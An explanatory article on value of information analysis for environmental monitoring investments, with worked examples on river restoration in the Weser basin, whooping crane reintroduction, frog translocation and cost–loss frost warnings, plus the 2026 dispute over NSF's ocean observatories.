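# Value of information analysis for public monitoring and observation investments

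## Monitoring as an input to decisions

Value of information (VoI) analysis estimates what data are worth from the decisions they could improve. Formally, the value of information is the expected gain from choosing an action after seeing the data instead of before, not counting the cost of the data. Statisticians and engineers developed the method in the 1960s, largely for business problems. Analysts have since applied it to medical research, nuclear waste and wildlife, and to the instruments governments use to monitor rivers, weather, air and the sea.

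Those instruments cost money every year, and somebody has to decide whether to buy them, keep them or switch them off. In 2026, the US government planned to remove an array of instruments from the Atlantic south of Greenland and dropped the plan only after senators objected (Mulkey, 2026, *Outrage rescued an important ocean research program. Crucial ones remain at risk*).

### The parts of a decision

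To value a river gauge, an analyst first identifies which users of its readings have a decision to make and what actions they are choosing between. The analyst then identifies the fact they are unsure of and how much better or worse each action turns out depending on that fact. Finally, the analyst works out which gauge readings, if any, would change their choice. The table shows these steps for three invented cases.

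| | River gauge | Satellite | Ocean mooring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Operator of a dam above a town | Regulator responsible for lakes | Coastal planning authority |
| Actions | Release water now, or hold it | Close a lake to swimmers, or leave it open | Build a lower or a higher sea wall |
| Uncertain fact | Whether a flood is coming | Whether the water is toxic | How far changing currents will raise the local sea level |
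| What is at stake | Flood damage; water lost for power and supply | Illness; lost recreation | Building costs; later flood damage |
| Data that could change the choice | A fast rise upstream | An image of an algal bloom | A weakening of the current beyond its usual swings |

The last column is the hardest to fill in because the planner may not make the choice for years, the mooring supplies only one of many inputs to it, and the planner may not know the mooring exists.

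Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, set out the same ingredients in general form: the available acts, the possible states of the world, the experiments one could run (which would include installing a gauge) and their possible results, a number for how much the decision maker likes each combination of these, and the probabilities.

*The value of information* (Macauley, 2006) introduces the basic terms with a small example. A farmer can harvest a whole crop today and clear $40,000, or spread the harvest over two days and clear $45,000 if tomorrow stays dry but $22,500 if heavy rain falls.

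The *state* is the fact that the decision depends on and that monitoring should reveal, in this case whether heavy rain falls tomorrow. A *payoff* is the result of an action in a given state. The farmer's payoffs are in dollars, but an analyst can also count lives or animals. The *prior* is the probability the farmer gives to rain before seeing a forecast, and the *prior decision* is the best action based on that probability alone. For a farmer who cares only about the average result, the prior decision is to harvest over two days as long as the chance of rain is below about 22 per cent. The *posterior* is the probability of rain after the farmer sees the forecast. If the forecast raises it above that threshold, the farmer harvests everything today and, if the rain comes, is $17,500 better off than without the forecast.

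Every VoI figure is a difference between two cases. One of them is the *counterfactual*, which consists of the data, decisions and outcomes that would have occurred otherwise, usually without the monitoring system. Decision-makers in the counterfactual usually still have some information. For example, Resources for the Future, a research institute that has worked with NASA since 2016 on valuing satellite data, considers a regulator who uses satellite measurements of water quality. The right comparison is with what that regulator would have done using the next-best source, perhaps water samples or aerial photographs. An analyst who instead compares the satellite with no information credits it with everything the samples would have shown anyway.

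An *ex ante* study estimates a monitoring system's value before anyone uses it, and an *ex post* study measures that value afterwards. The two are easy to confuse in hindsight. In 1995, after heavy rain flooded many parts of California, D. James Baker, then head of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, wrote that a forecast of that winter's deluge would have been worth whatever research it took. Macauley, who quotes him, replies that this conclusion is much easier to reach after the fact. Beforehand, nobody knew which winter would bring the floods, and how much a forecasting system is worth depends on all the winters, including those when it changes nothing.

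### Data that cannot change an action

The method's central rule, which follows from the definition, is that data have no value if no possible reading would change the decision, however accurate or interesting the data are. In the standard theory, the value also cannot be negative, because a lone decision maker can always ignore free information.

Macauley writes that information has no value when the decision maker is already certain, rightly or wrongly, when a mistake would cause no loss, or when no action is possible. She thinks the last condition applies to many people in developing countries, for whom a more accurate storm forecast is worth little because they can do so little in response. In the farmer's case, a perfect forecast is worth most, a little under $3,900, when the farmer is exactly undecided between the two harvests. Its value falls to zero as the farmer's belief approaches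 certainty in either direction.

Her example of a mistake that costs little is less convincing. She argues that Americans keep building houses on floodplains because federal flood insurance reduces their losses, so better floodplain maps change little. That may be true of the homeowner's decision, but the insurance shifts the loss to the insurer, and a better map would have value for an insurer free to vary its premiums or refuse cover. Whether data have value therefore depends on whose decisions and losses the analyst includes.

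The estimated value of monitoring also depends on which actions the analyst considers. Raiffa and Schlaifer acknowledged that every analysis begins with "a purely intuitive selection" of the courses of action that seem worth considering. An estimate of zero can therefore mean either that no reading would change the decision or merely that the analyst left out the action that a reading would have supported. This problem is worst when monitoring for surprises, because nobody can yet name the response.

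The rule also concerns what data *could* change, judged before anyone has seen them. In *Beyond expected values*, Akinlotan, Warne and colleagues (2023) work through a disease test at a site where conservationists might release frogs. A negative result would change the plan and add about 17 frogs to the expected population, while a positive result would leave the plan alone and add none. Before the test, the expected gain is about 10 frogs, with a 40 per cent risk that the test changes nothing. If that happens, people may call the test worthless in retrospect, but it was still worth doing if an expected gain of 10 frogs justified the cost. Akinlotan and colleagues want analysts to report the 40 per cent risk as well, for managers who cannot afford a wasted test. That seems right for a small agency with money for one survey.

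People also monitor for reasons unrelated to a pending decision. Scientists want to understand the atmosphere and the ocean whether or not anyone acts on the results, and Macauley explicitly sets this scientific value aside. Where a statute obliges an agency to monitor, the remaining question is how cheaply it can collect the data. In Macauley's fictional example, an agency must track invasive plants and spends $20 million a year on collecting field data, four fifths of it on getting to the sites. A new space sensor that cut the access cost by 5 to 8 per cent would save between $0.8 million and $1.28 million a year. This saving does not show whether the duty itself is sensible.

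Value of information analysis captures only part of the value of monitoring for accountability. People who live beside a refinery may want an air monitor there to see whether the owner complies with its permit, even if they can do nothing about a breach. If the owner pollutes less because it is being watched, the analysis can count that benefit, since the monitor has changed someone's action, though not that of the people reading it. The analysis does not count the public's claim simply to know.

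### Origins and spread

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) convinced Raiffa that classical statistics was the wrong approach to analysis for decision making. The book he then wrote with Schlaifer at the Harvard Business School separates two problems. In the first, the data are in, and the decision maker picks the act with the best expected payoff under the posterior. The second, which they called preposterior analysis, arises before any data are collected, so any valuation of a gauge that does not yet exist takes this form. The analyst finds the best act for each possible result and averages the payoffs, weighting each result by how probable it looks today. The value of the information is that average minus the expected payoff of the best act under the prior.

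Five years later Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, published "Information Value Theory", a short paper reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He objected to measuring information by probabilities alone, as in Claude Shannon's theory of communication. He pointed out that, by this measure, losing everything on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally likely.

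His own example was a company bidding for a contract, unsure of both its costs and the lowest rival bid. The range of possible rival bids was only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but learning the rival bid was worth 27 times as much, because it would let the company control whether it won the contract, while knowing its costs would only help it avoid an unprofitable one. The size of an uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to the value of removing it. Learning both facts together was worth slightly more than the sum of their separate values, so analysts who value a network's instruments one at a time may misjudge what they are worth together.

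Published applications of value of information analysis increased substantially between 1990 and 2011, particularly in medicine, where analysts used the method to set research priorities. Engineers used it where sampling was expensive. In *Value-of-Information Analysis for Nuclear Waste Storage Tanks*, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (2008) studied 177 tanks at the Hanford Site in Washington State, where finding out what the tanks contained cost millions of dollars and decisions about treating the waste had consequences in the hundreds of millions. Environmental applications in the same two decades included streamflow forecasts for hydropower on the Columbia River, El Niño forecasts for the Panama Canal and water-quality data for the North Sea. According to Akinlotan and colleagues, ecologists began using the method in large numbers only recently.

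Economists have been valuing weather information for farmers since the 1960s, longer than most other kinds of information, in studies of haymaking, irrigation and raisins, among other things. Macauley later tried, with NASA's support, to develop a common framework for valuing satellite data. She cites the economist William Nordhaus, who concluded in 1986 that perfect information was worth about one per cent of the value of output in all the studies he knew. That is a large sum in an industry worth billions, but many observers wonder why it is not larger. Macauley's answer is partly that using information costs money and that cheaper substitutes often exist.

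### What is different about public monitoring

The company in Howard's example would pay for its information, use it and keep the gain. A public monitoring agency, however, usually gives its data away, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. The value of a gauge is therefore the sum of the gains from all the decisions it improves, many of them made by people the agency doesn't know.

One valuation of Landsat, the long-running American series of land-imaging satellites, relied on a survey of people who downloaded images directly from the US Geological Survey. Ryker, Miller and Newman (2014) acknowledge that it left out the gains to users of products that others had made from those images, so the result understates the benefit to society by an unknown amount. The same difficulty arises with other observing systems, and in 2012 a US task force had to assess 362 of them against 13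 areas of social benefit. Even free data take money, staff and equipment to use, and Macauley cites a National Research Council finding that most state and local decision makers lack these resources for remote-sensing data. An estimate should include such people only if somebody also pays to make the data usable for them.

One body often pays for monitoring that mainly benefits others. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a $368 million network of over 900 instruments, according to R&D World's *Trump administration to dismantle ocean observatories that provide data freely to researchers*. The Ocean Observatories Initiative's *Announcement on NSF OOI Descoping* (2026) set out a plan to remove everything in the water at four of the arrays. NSF would have saved money, but most of the loss would have fallen on others. NSF stopped the removal on 18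 June 2026. Its *Update on Ocean Observatories Initiative* acknowledged the concerns of people who had told the agency they relied on the data, and promised an expert panel to assess what observations are needed and what other sources exist. A VoI study would begin with those questions, but NSF put them to a panel after the removal had begun. The protest was good evidence that the data had users, but much weaker evidence of how much they stood to lose.

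Markets seldom supply that figure, because nobody buys or sells outcomes such as a cleaner lake or a prevented drowning. Macauley suggests asking agencies what they would do without the data, and how much more their work would cost or how much worse the results would be. To answer usefully, an agency has to report the money saved and the improvement in its work, not just call the data "terrific".

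Interruptions also damage long records, because nobody can go back and measure two missing years of ocean temperature. An analyst looking for slow change must then judge whether a shift across the gap happened in the water or came from the replacement instruments. The observatories had more than ten years of data when the removals began, and R&D World warned of permanent gaps. One array, the Endurance, was already out of the water when NSF changed course, and the agency said it planned to redeploy the equipment after servicing. Each additional year of measurements makes all the earlier years more useful, so an analyst who values each year separately will underestimate the benefit.

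## Calculating the value of perfect information

Perfect information reveals the true state with certainty before anyone has to act. No instrument achieves this, but the calculation is short and its result is a ceiling on what any data about that state can be worth. The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is:

EVPI = E[max over actions of payoff] − max over actions of E[payoff]

E is the expectation, the average over the possible states weighted by their prior probabilities. "Max over actions" means choosing the action with the highest payoff. The two halves of the formula apply these steps in a different order. In E[max], the decision maker learns the state and picks the best action for it. The analyst then averages the payoffs over the states, because nobody yet knows which one the perfect source will reveal. In max E, the decision maker has to pick a single action without knowing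 the state, and so picks the prior decision, the action with the highest average payoff.

An analyst can also calculate EVPI by finding how much better the best action in each state would have done than the prior decision, then averaging these shortfalls across states. Decision theorists call each shortfall *regret*, so EVPI is the average regret of the prior decision. The formula assumes that the decision maker cares only about the average result. Canessa, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues (2015), in *When do we need more data?*, note that an analyst can allow for other attitudes to risk by replacing the payoffs with utilities, which measure how much the decision maker values each outcome.

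### Restoring the Weser

*The value of information in water quality monitoring and management* (Luhede, Yaqine and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula to the basin of the Weser, a river in northern Germany that carries nitrogen into the North Sea. European law requires such waters to reach good ecological status by 2027. The study reduces the problem to two states (the river is already in a good state or it is not) and two actions (the manager restores it or does nothing).

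A river in a good state is worth €200 million a year, a figure scaled down from a European Commission estimate for all of Germany, and one in a bad state is worth nothing. Restoration costs €90 million a year and is assumed to always succeed. The prior probability that the river is already in a good state is 0.1, because a government report found fewer than 10 per cent of German water bodies in a good state. The table gives the payoffs in millions of euros a year.

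| | River already good (0.1) | River bad (0.9) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 200 | 0 | 20 |
| Restore | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Best action for each state | 200 | 110 | 119 |

The prior decision is to restore the river, with an expected payoff of 110. With perfect information, the manager would do nothing if the river was good and restore it if it was bad, for an expected payoff of 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 110 = 119. EVPI is therefore 119 − 110 = 9, or €9 million a year. All of this value comes from the 10% chance that the river is already good, in which case the manager saves €90 million by avoiding unnecessary work.

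The 0.1 is the share of the basin's rivers that are good, not the chance that one river is good. If each river costs the same to restore, a perfect survey would save a tenth of the restoration cost every year. The value of perfect information is still €9 million, but the survey would have to identify which rivers don't need restoring.

### How close the decision is

The same steps give a general result. Let *v* be the yearly value of a good river, *c* the cost of restoration and *p* the prior probability that the river is already good. Restoring pays *v* − *c* in either state, and doing nothing pays *pv* on average. The manager is indifferent when these are equal, which happens at

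*p* = 1 − *c*/*v*

This is the *switching threshold*, the probability at which the best action changes. For the Weser it is 0.55. The expected payoff with perfect information is *pv* + (1 − *p*)(*v* − *c*). Subtracting the payoff of the prior decision gives:

- below the threshold, where the manager would restore: EVPI = *pc*
- above the threshold, where the manager would do nothing: EVPI = (1 − *p*)(*v* − *c*)

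Below the threshold, EVPI is the probability that restoration is unnecessary multiplied by its cost. Above the threshold, it is the probability that the river is bad multiplied by the net gain the manager would miss by not restoring it. EVPI therefore rises linearly from zero at *p* = 0 to a peak at the threshold, then falls linearly to zero at *p* = 1. As with the farmer's forecast, information is worth most where the choice is hardest, which is not necessarily where the state is most uncertain. For the Weser, EVPI peaks at €49.5 million a year, at a prior of 0.55.

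If restoration cost only €50 million, the manager would restore the river even when it was probably fine, and the threshold would rise to 0.75. EVPI at that threshold is 0.75 × 50 = €37.5 million. Luhede and colleagues state a value of more than €40 million in their text, which is inconsistent with their own formula. Their figure of €50 million for a restoration cost of €100 million is correct.

*pc* does not depend on the value of a good river. Below the threshold the manager restores the river anyway, so information can only save the cost of needless work. Luhede and colleagues chose a value of €200 million from a range of roughly €115 million to €450 million, and EVPI is €9 million a year throughout that range. They also argue that a more valuable river can make information less valuable, because acting becomes more sensible than measuring. For perfect information, this is true only when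 EVPI is measured as a share of the river's value. In euros, EVPI rises from zero when a good river is worth €90 million to €9 million when it is worth €100 million, and stays there. The argument does hold in euros for data that can mislead, because wrongly concluding that the river is good costs more when a good river is worth more.

The example assumes that restoration always succeeds, but EVPI would stay at €9 million as long as restoration improved a bad river more than half the time. Below that rate, the manager would not restore without the information. EVPI would then fall quickly, reaching zero at a success rate of 45 per cent, where restoration would not repay its cost even in a river known to be bad.

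Ecologists often find VoI figures lower than they expected. *Why shouldn't I collect more data?* (Holden, Akinlotan and colleagues, 2024) examines the reason and proves that, with two states and two actions, the value cannot exceed half the largest gap between the actions' payoffs in any one state. On the Weser, the gap is €90 million if the river is good and €110 million if it is bad, so no prior could bring EVPI above €55 million. In half of the paper's randomly generated problems of this size, the value was zero because one action was at least as good as the other in both states. Random payoffs probably exaggerate how often this happens in practice, since few people commission a study of a decision with an obvious answer. But the average value rose with the number of states and actions, so reducing a problem to two of each may understate the value of data.

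Perfect information can be worth a lot of money even when it improves the expected result only slightly. The review *Optimal design of observational studies* (2016) describes an analysis of North Sea herring by Mäntyniemi and colleagues (2009). They found that the fishing industry should pay up to 240 million Norwegian crowns to learn whether the number of young fish levels off or declines as the number of parents grows, although this knowledge would improve the expected result by only 1.6 per cent.

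### Choosing a prior

The Weser result depends heavily on the prior of 0.1. EVPI rises from €1.8 million a year at a prior of 0.02 to €27 million at 0.3. According to the government report, less than 10 per cent of water bodies were good, so 0.1 is the highest prior it supports. That percentage is also a national figure applied to one basin.

The standard theory uses the decision maker's prior. This is enough for a company spending its own money, but in public monitoring the manager's beliefs determine the decision made without new information, and the public bears the consequences. Suppose a manager thinks the river is 70 per cent likely to be good and does nothing, while the best evidence supports 10 per cent. Using the manager's probabilities, perfect information is worth €33 million a year. Using the evidence-based probabilities, it is worth €99 million, because it raises the expected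 payoff from €20 million to €119 million. But showing the manager the existing evidence would achieve €90 million of this gain. An analyst should credit a new instrument only with the remaining €9 million, unless there is good reason to think the manager would ignore a briefing on that evidence but believe the instrument.

When analysts have no survey data from which to derive a prior, they ask experts. Runge, Converse and Lyons (2011) did this in *Which uncertainty?* for whooping cranes, an endangered species that conservationists had been reintroducing to eastern North America since 2001. The adults survived well but produced few young. By the spring of 2009, only three of 41 nests with eggs had hatched chicks, and one of those had produced a fledgling. In most of the failures, the birds had abandoned their nests for unknown reasons.

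At a workshop in March 2009, crane experts listed 34 possible explanations and allocated points among them to find the eight most plausible. Each expert then divided 40 points among the eight according to how strongly they believed each one, heard the others' evidence and could revise the scores. Asking for independent answers before any discussion makes it harder for one forceful person to steer the group. The average scores became the prior, which gave 29.1 per cent to harassment by black flies, 22.8 per cent to a shortage of food at the refuge where the cranes nested, and 10 per cent to human disturbance. The experts also predicted how the cranes would respond to seven management strategies under each explanation.

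The EVPI of an average prior is never lower than the average of the experts' separate EVPIs, and it can be much higher. If one expert gives the Weser a 0.1 chance of being good and another gives it 0.9, perfect information is worth €9 million under the first prior and €11 million under the second, but €45 million under the average prior of 0.5. The higher value seems right if the disagreement reflects real doubt. It means that monitoring can be most valuable to an agency when each of its advisers considers it unnecessary.

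Overconfident experts give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, which usually lowers EVPI. If an expert gives the Weser a probability of 0.02 when the evidence justifies 0.1, EVPI falls from €9 million to €1.8 million. Overconfidence can raise EVPI if it moves the prior towards the threshold. If restoration cost €50 million and an expert said 0.75 when the evidence justified 0.5, EVPI would rise from €25 million to €37.5 million.

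Analysts can ask experts how confident they are in their answers, but Runge and colleagues did not. They acknowledge the debate about expert accuracy but argue that managers often have nothing else to go on, and that monitoring will test the experts' figures anyway. The second argument is weak where overconfidence does the most harm: if an overconfident prior makes monitoring look worthless, no one will collect the data that would correct it. Reporting EVPI across a range of priors is a better safeguard. The peak EVPI is the most that perfect information could be worth to anyone who accepts the payoffs.

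When analysts cannot agree on a prior, they can instead choose the decision rule that minimizes the worst-case expected regret over all possible true effects. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) takes this approach, starting from an initial estimate of a policy's effect and its standard error. It then calculates the cost at which a follow-up study stops being worthwhile.

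For 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout of each, the method gave a median break-even cost of about $3,500 and a mean of $310,000, so a few programmes accounted for most of the value of further research. The method needs an initial estimate, which a manager of an unmeasured river does not have, and it leaves out any benefit lost while waiting for the follow-up.

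### Ranking uncertainties

Most decisions involve several unknowns, and a monitoring budget rarely covers them all. The *expected value of partial perfect information* (EVPPI) is the value of learning one of them exactly while the others stay uncertain. For an unknown *x*:

EVPPI = E over *x* [max over actions of E[payoff, given *x*]] − max over actions of E[payoff]

For each possible value of *x*, the analyst averages each action's payoff over the remaining unknowns and picks the best action. The analyst then averages those best payoffs over the possible values of *x* and subtracts the payoff of the prior decision. Howard's bidding company used this calculation to value knowledge of a rival's bid separately from knowledge of its own costs.

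Runge and colleagues used EVPPI to choose which explanation for the cranes' failure they should test. They scored each strategy from 0 to 1 on a combination of four objectives, with breeding success counting for about 60 per cent. The best strategy on existing information was to restore the refuge's meadows, which would give the birds more food. Its expected score was 0.590. Perfect information would raise the expected score to 0.707, so EVPI was 0.117. The table shows the sources of this gain.

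| Explanation | Prior | Best strategy if true | Gain over restoring meadows | Share of EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black flies | 29.1% | Stop collecting eggs | 0.216 | 54% |
| Food shortage at refuge | 22.8% | Restore meadows | 0 | under 1% |
| Rearing by costumed humans | 11.9% | Keep people away | 0.056 | 6% |
| Human disturbance | 10.0% | Swap eggs | 0.377 | 32% |
| Egg collection by biologists | 4.4% | Swap eggs | 0.226 | 8% |
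| Three others | 21.9% | Restore meadows | 0 | under 1% each |

Food shortage was the second most likely explanation, but testing it would have had almost no value, because restoring the meadows was the best strategy if it was true and still scored best across the remaining explanations if it was false. Human disturbance was less than half as likely but accounted for about a third of the value, because confirming it would lead to a very different strategy with a much higher score. Multiplying each explanation's prior by the gain from confirming it gives the shares in the last column. These shares add up to the whole EVPI because the decision would change only if an explanation were confirmed. Partial values usually do not add up to the EVPI.

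Restoring meadows gave the most breeding pairs under every explanation, so perfect information had no value for the objective of maximising pairs. It would, however, increase the expected number of young raised per pair from 0.185 to 0.232. A monitoring programme should therefore concentrate on breeding success.

The ranking is less certain than the percentages make it appear. The experts predicted that, if black flies were the cause, the best response would be to stop biologists collecting eggs from apparently abandoned nests, with a score of 0.589 against 0.425 for killing the flies. Runge and colleagues could not tell whether the experts meant this or whether it resulted from fatigue, ambiguous wording or the averaging. If stopping egg collection had scored no better than killing flies, the contribution of black flies would have fallen from 0.063 to 0.015 and human disturbance would have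 ranked first. That new ranking would also have been uncertain, because it depended on the strategy of swapping eggs for ones closer to hatching, for which the experts predicted high adult survival that Runge and colleagues could not explain.

EVPI could also understate the value of research if the true cause was missing from the list of eight, or overstate it if the true cause combined several of them. By 2015 the managers were still very unsure why the cranes failed to breed. *Prioritizing uncertainties to improve management of a reintroduction program* (Converse, 2020) recalculated the value of information with a refined set of explanations. A high EVPPI shows that an answer would be useful, but the uncertainty may still be hard to resolve.

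### From perfect information to a real instrument

EVPI is most useful for ruling instruments out. If a proposed network costs more than €9 million a year and the Weser decision is its only use, the agency can reject it without working out how accurate it would be. If the network also served other decisions, the agency would need to calculate a separate EVPI for each.

The formula also assumes that the information arrives before the manager has to act. If the manager delayed restoring the Weser for a year to wait for results, the expected payoff that year would be €20 million instead of €110 million, a loss of €90 million, which equals ten years of EVPI.

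A common error is to report EVPI as the value of a particular instrument. Imperfect monitoring is worth less. On the Weser, imperfect nitrogen monitoring was worth only €2.21 million a year. Akinlotan and colleagues give another example, taken from Canessa and colleagues, in which 50 of 100 frogs could be moved to a new site that may have a deadly fungus. Moving them would lead to a total population of 135 if the site is free of the fungus and 55 if it is not. At even odds that averages 95, so without further information it is better to leave the frogs where they are and keep the population at 100. Perfect information would raise the expected population to 117.5, a gain of 17.5 frogs. The real test, which misses the fungus 27 per cent of the time, is worth about 10 frogs.

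The error can be even larger. If the managers were 80 per cent sure that the fungus was present, perfect information would be worth seven frogs, but the test would be worth nothing because even a negative result would leave the site too risky to use.

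## Calculating the value of imperfect measurements

Real instruments make errors, so a manager who relies on one has to act on a reading, without knowing the true state. The *expected value of imperfect information* (EVII) is the value of data that can mislead in this way. Much of the literature calls it the expected value of sample information (EVSI). For a reading *y*:

EVII = E over *y* [max over actions of E[payoff, given *y*]] − max over actions of E[payoff]

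This is the EVPPI formula with a reading in place of an exactly known quantity. If each reading could occur in only one state, it would reveal the state, and EVII would equal EVPI.

### From readings to actions

Raiffa and Schlaifer's preposterior analysis gives EVII in six steps:

1. List the readings the instrument could give.
2. Estimate the probability of each reading in each state. These probabilities are the *likelihoods*.
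3. Multiply each likelihood by the prior probability of its state, and add up the results for each reading. This gives the overall probability of the reading.
4. Find the posterior by Bayes' rule: the probability of a state, given a reading, is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the overall probability of the reading.
5. For each reading, choose the action with the highest expected payoff under the posterior.
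6. Average these payoffs, weighting each by the probability of its reading, and subtract the expected payoff of the prior decision.

Suppose the manager on the Weser can use a test that is right 95 per cent of the time, whether the river is good or bad. The prior probability that a river is good is 0.1, and the payoffs are in millions of euros a year, as before.

| | Test reads "good" | Test reads "bad" |
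|---|---|---|
| Probability if the river is good | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Probability if the river is bad | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Overall probability | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Posterior probability that the river is good | 0.679 | 0.006 |
| Expected payoff of doing nothing | 135.7 | 1.2 |
| Expected payoff of restoring | 110 | 110 |
| Best action | Do nothing | Restore |

With the test, the average payoff is 0.14 × 135.7 + 0.86 × 110 = 113.6, in millions of euros a year. Without it, the decision is to restore, which pays €110 million a year. The expected value of imperfect information (EVII) is the difference, €3.6 million a year, or 40 per cent of the €9 million that perfect information would be worth.

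A test this accurate loses more than half of the possible value because good rivers are rare. Among 100 equal rivers, 10 are good, and the test classifies 9.5 of them as good on average. It also classifies 4.5 of the 90 bad rivers as good, so nearly a third of the rivers the manager leaves alone need restoring. Leaving the 9.5 good rivers alone saves €8.55 million a year, but leaving the 4.5 bad ones alone forgoes €4.95 million, so the net gain is €3.6 million. The opposite error, restoring a good river that the test classified as bad, costs only €0.45 million a year.

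Expressing the probabilities as odds shows which readings can change the decision. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the *likelihood ratio*, or how many times as probable the reading is in one state as in the other. The prior odds that a Weser river is good are 1 to 9, and the odds at the switching threshold of 0.55 are 11 to 9. A reading must be at least 11 times as probable from a good river as from a bad one before the manager should leave the river alone. With the 95 per cent test, a reading of "good" is 19 times as probable. With a test that is right 90 per cent of the time, it is only 9 times as probable, so that test cannot change the decision and has no value here.

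The value of the 95 per cent test is also more sensitive to the assumptions than EVPI is. If only 6 per cent of the rivers were good, perfect information would still be worth €5.4 million a year, but the test would be worth nothing. A share that low is realistic, because 10 per cent is the highest prior that the evidence supports. The value of the test also falls from €7.4 million to zero as the assumed value of a good river rises from €115 million to €280 million, whereas EVPI is the same across the plausible range of river values.

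### Why the value cannot be negative

EVII is never negative for a single decision maker who uses the data correctly and may ignore them. Let *d* be the prior decision. The proof takes two lines:

For every *y*: max over actions of E[payoff, given *y*] ≥ E[payoff of *d*, given *y*]

Averaged over *y*: E over *y* [max over actions of E[payoff, given *y*]] ≥ E[payoff of *d*]

The first line holds because *d* is still available after the reading, so the best action is at least as good as *d*. Averaging the right-hand side over all possible readings gives the expected payoff of *d* before any reading. EVII is the left-hand side of the second line minus its right-hand side, so it is at least zero.

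To use the data correctly, the manager needs to know how often the instrument is wrong. Suppose the manager leaves alone every river that the 90 per cent test rates "good". Among 100 rivers, the manager would leave alone 9 good ones and 9 bad ones. This would save €8.1 million a year on the good rivers but forgo €9.9 million a year on the bad ones, leaving the manager €1.8 million a year worse off than with no test.

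The guarantee that free data do no harm also requires that the agency be able to ignore a reading. It no longer holds if a rule obliges the agency to act on every reading above a limit. The proof also covers only one decision maker, and free data can do harm when other people respond to them too.

### Valuing nitrogen readings

Nobody knows the error rate of a real river survey in advance, so an analyst has to estimate the likelihoods. Luhede and colleagues estimated them from official measurements of total nitrogen in the Weser basin from 2000 to 2018. They grouped the measurements by whether the water body was in a good or bad state, and fitted a probability distribution to each group. A gamma distribution fitted the bad group best. For the good group they used a four-parameter beta distribution, which lets the analyst set the lowest and highest possible values from the data.

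The height of each fitted curve at a given nitrogen concentration is the likelihood of that reading. Luhede and colleagues drew 10,000 random readings from the fitted distributions, found the best action for each and averaged the payoffs. This gave an EVII of €2.21 million a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of €2.06 million to €2.84 million. That is about a quarter of the €9 million ceiling, and about the value of a yes-or-no test that is right 94 per cent of the time.

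The same readings would be worth a larger share of EVPI if the options were closer in expected value. With a restoration cost of €100 million and a prior of 0.5, they would be worth €30 million, compared with an EVPI of €50 million. An analyst therefore cannot estimate EVII as a fixed fraction of EVPI.

The confidence interval is narrow because it covers only part of the uncertainty. Luhede and colleagues obtained it by repeating the simulation 1,000 times, so it shows how much the result varies between sets of simulated readings. It leaves out uncertainty about the prior, the restoration cost and the value of a good river, as well as the uncertainty that comes from having so few measurements from good rivers.

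That shortage matters because a measurement has value only if it can change the decision, which takes a reading at least 11 times as probable from a good river as from a bad one. Such readings should lie mostly at low concentrations, where bad rivers seldom appear. The likelihood ratio there depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curves. When Luhede and colleagues tried other distributions, the general pattern stayed the same but the values changed.

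The fit also rests on several assumptions about the measurements:

- Nitrogen stands in for the ecological state, although European law defines that state mainly by the plants and animals in the water.
- All years, places and types of river share the same two distributions. Luhede and colleagues pooled the data because they had so few good rivers, and acknowledge that this gives more weight to the places that agencies sampled most often.
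- The manager decides on the strength of one reading. A real programme would sample a river repeatedly and could average out some of the fluctuation, so its data could be worth more. The gain would be smaller than the number of samples suggests, because a river that is unusual for its type stays unusual in every sample.

Using a prior of 0.1 for every river is also a problem, because it treats the manager as having no nitrogen data, even though the study's likelihoods come from 19 years of monitoring in the same basin. The manager would already have a much better idea of the state of a river with a long record, so another reading would usually add less.

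### Warnings and the cost–loss ratio

A weather service issues the same forecast to many users without knowing what each stands to lose. In the *cost–loss model*, each user can pay a cost *C* for protection, or go without and suffer a loss *L* if the event happens. *L* includes only the loss that protection would prevent, since other damage occurs either way. The model describes each user by a single number, the ratio *C*/*L*.

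If the event has probability *p*, going without protection costs *pL* on average, so the user should protect when *p* is at least *C*/*L*. This *cost–loss ratio*, written α, is the user's switching threshold. A grower who can spend €100 to save a €1,000 crop from frost has a ratio of 0.1 and should act when the chance of frost is 10 per cent or more.

The quality of a yes-or-no warning depends on two numbers. The hit rate *H* is the share of events that a warning precedes. The false alarm rate *F* is the share of occasions without an event on which the user receives a warning anyway. If the event happens on a fraction *s* of occasions, the average expense per occasion, in units of *L*, is:

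- without warnings: min(α, *s*), because the user either always protects, at a cost of α, or never does, and loses *s* on average
- with perfect warnings: *s*α, because the user pays for protection only when the event is coming
- with the actual warnings: α[*Hs* + *F*(1 − *s*)] + *s*(1 − *H*), which is the cost of protecting after every warning plus the loss from the events that no warning preceded

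*Relative economic value* is the saving from the actual warnings divided by the saving from perfect ones:

*V* = (min(α, *s*) − α[*Hs* + *F*(1 − *s*)] − *s*(1 − *H*)) / (min(α, *s*) − *s*α)

*Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (Yi and Seo, 2026) gives the formula in this form for ice warnings on South Korean expressways. A *V* of 1 means the warnings are perfect, and 0 means they save nothing compared with knowing only how often the event happens. For a user who is better off following the warnings, *V* is EVII divided by EVPI. The Weser decision also fits the model, with a bad river as the event and restoration as the protection. Its cost–loss ratio is 90/200 = 0.45, and the formula gives the 95 per cent test a value of 0.4, which matches the EVII of €3.6 million divided by the EVPI of €9 million.

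Suppose frost occurs on one night in ten, and the warnings have a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.1. The table gives the average expense per night for growers who each have €100 at stake.

| Cost–loss ratio | No warnings | Following the warnings | Perfect warnings | Relative economic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | €2.00 | €2.34 | €0.20 | −0.19 |
| 0.05 | €5.00 | €2.85 | €0.50 | 0.48 |
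| 0.1 | €10.00 | €3.70 | €1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | €10.00 | €5.40 | €2.00 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | €10.00 | €10.50 | €5.00 | −0.10 |

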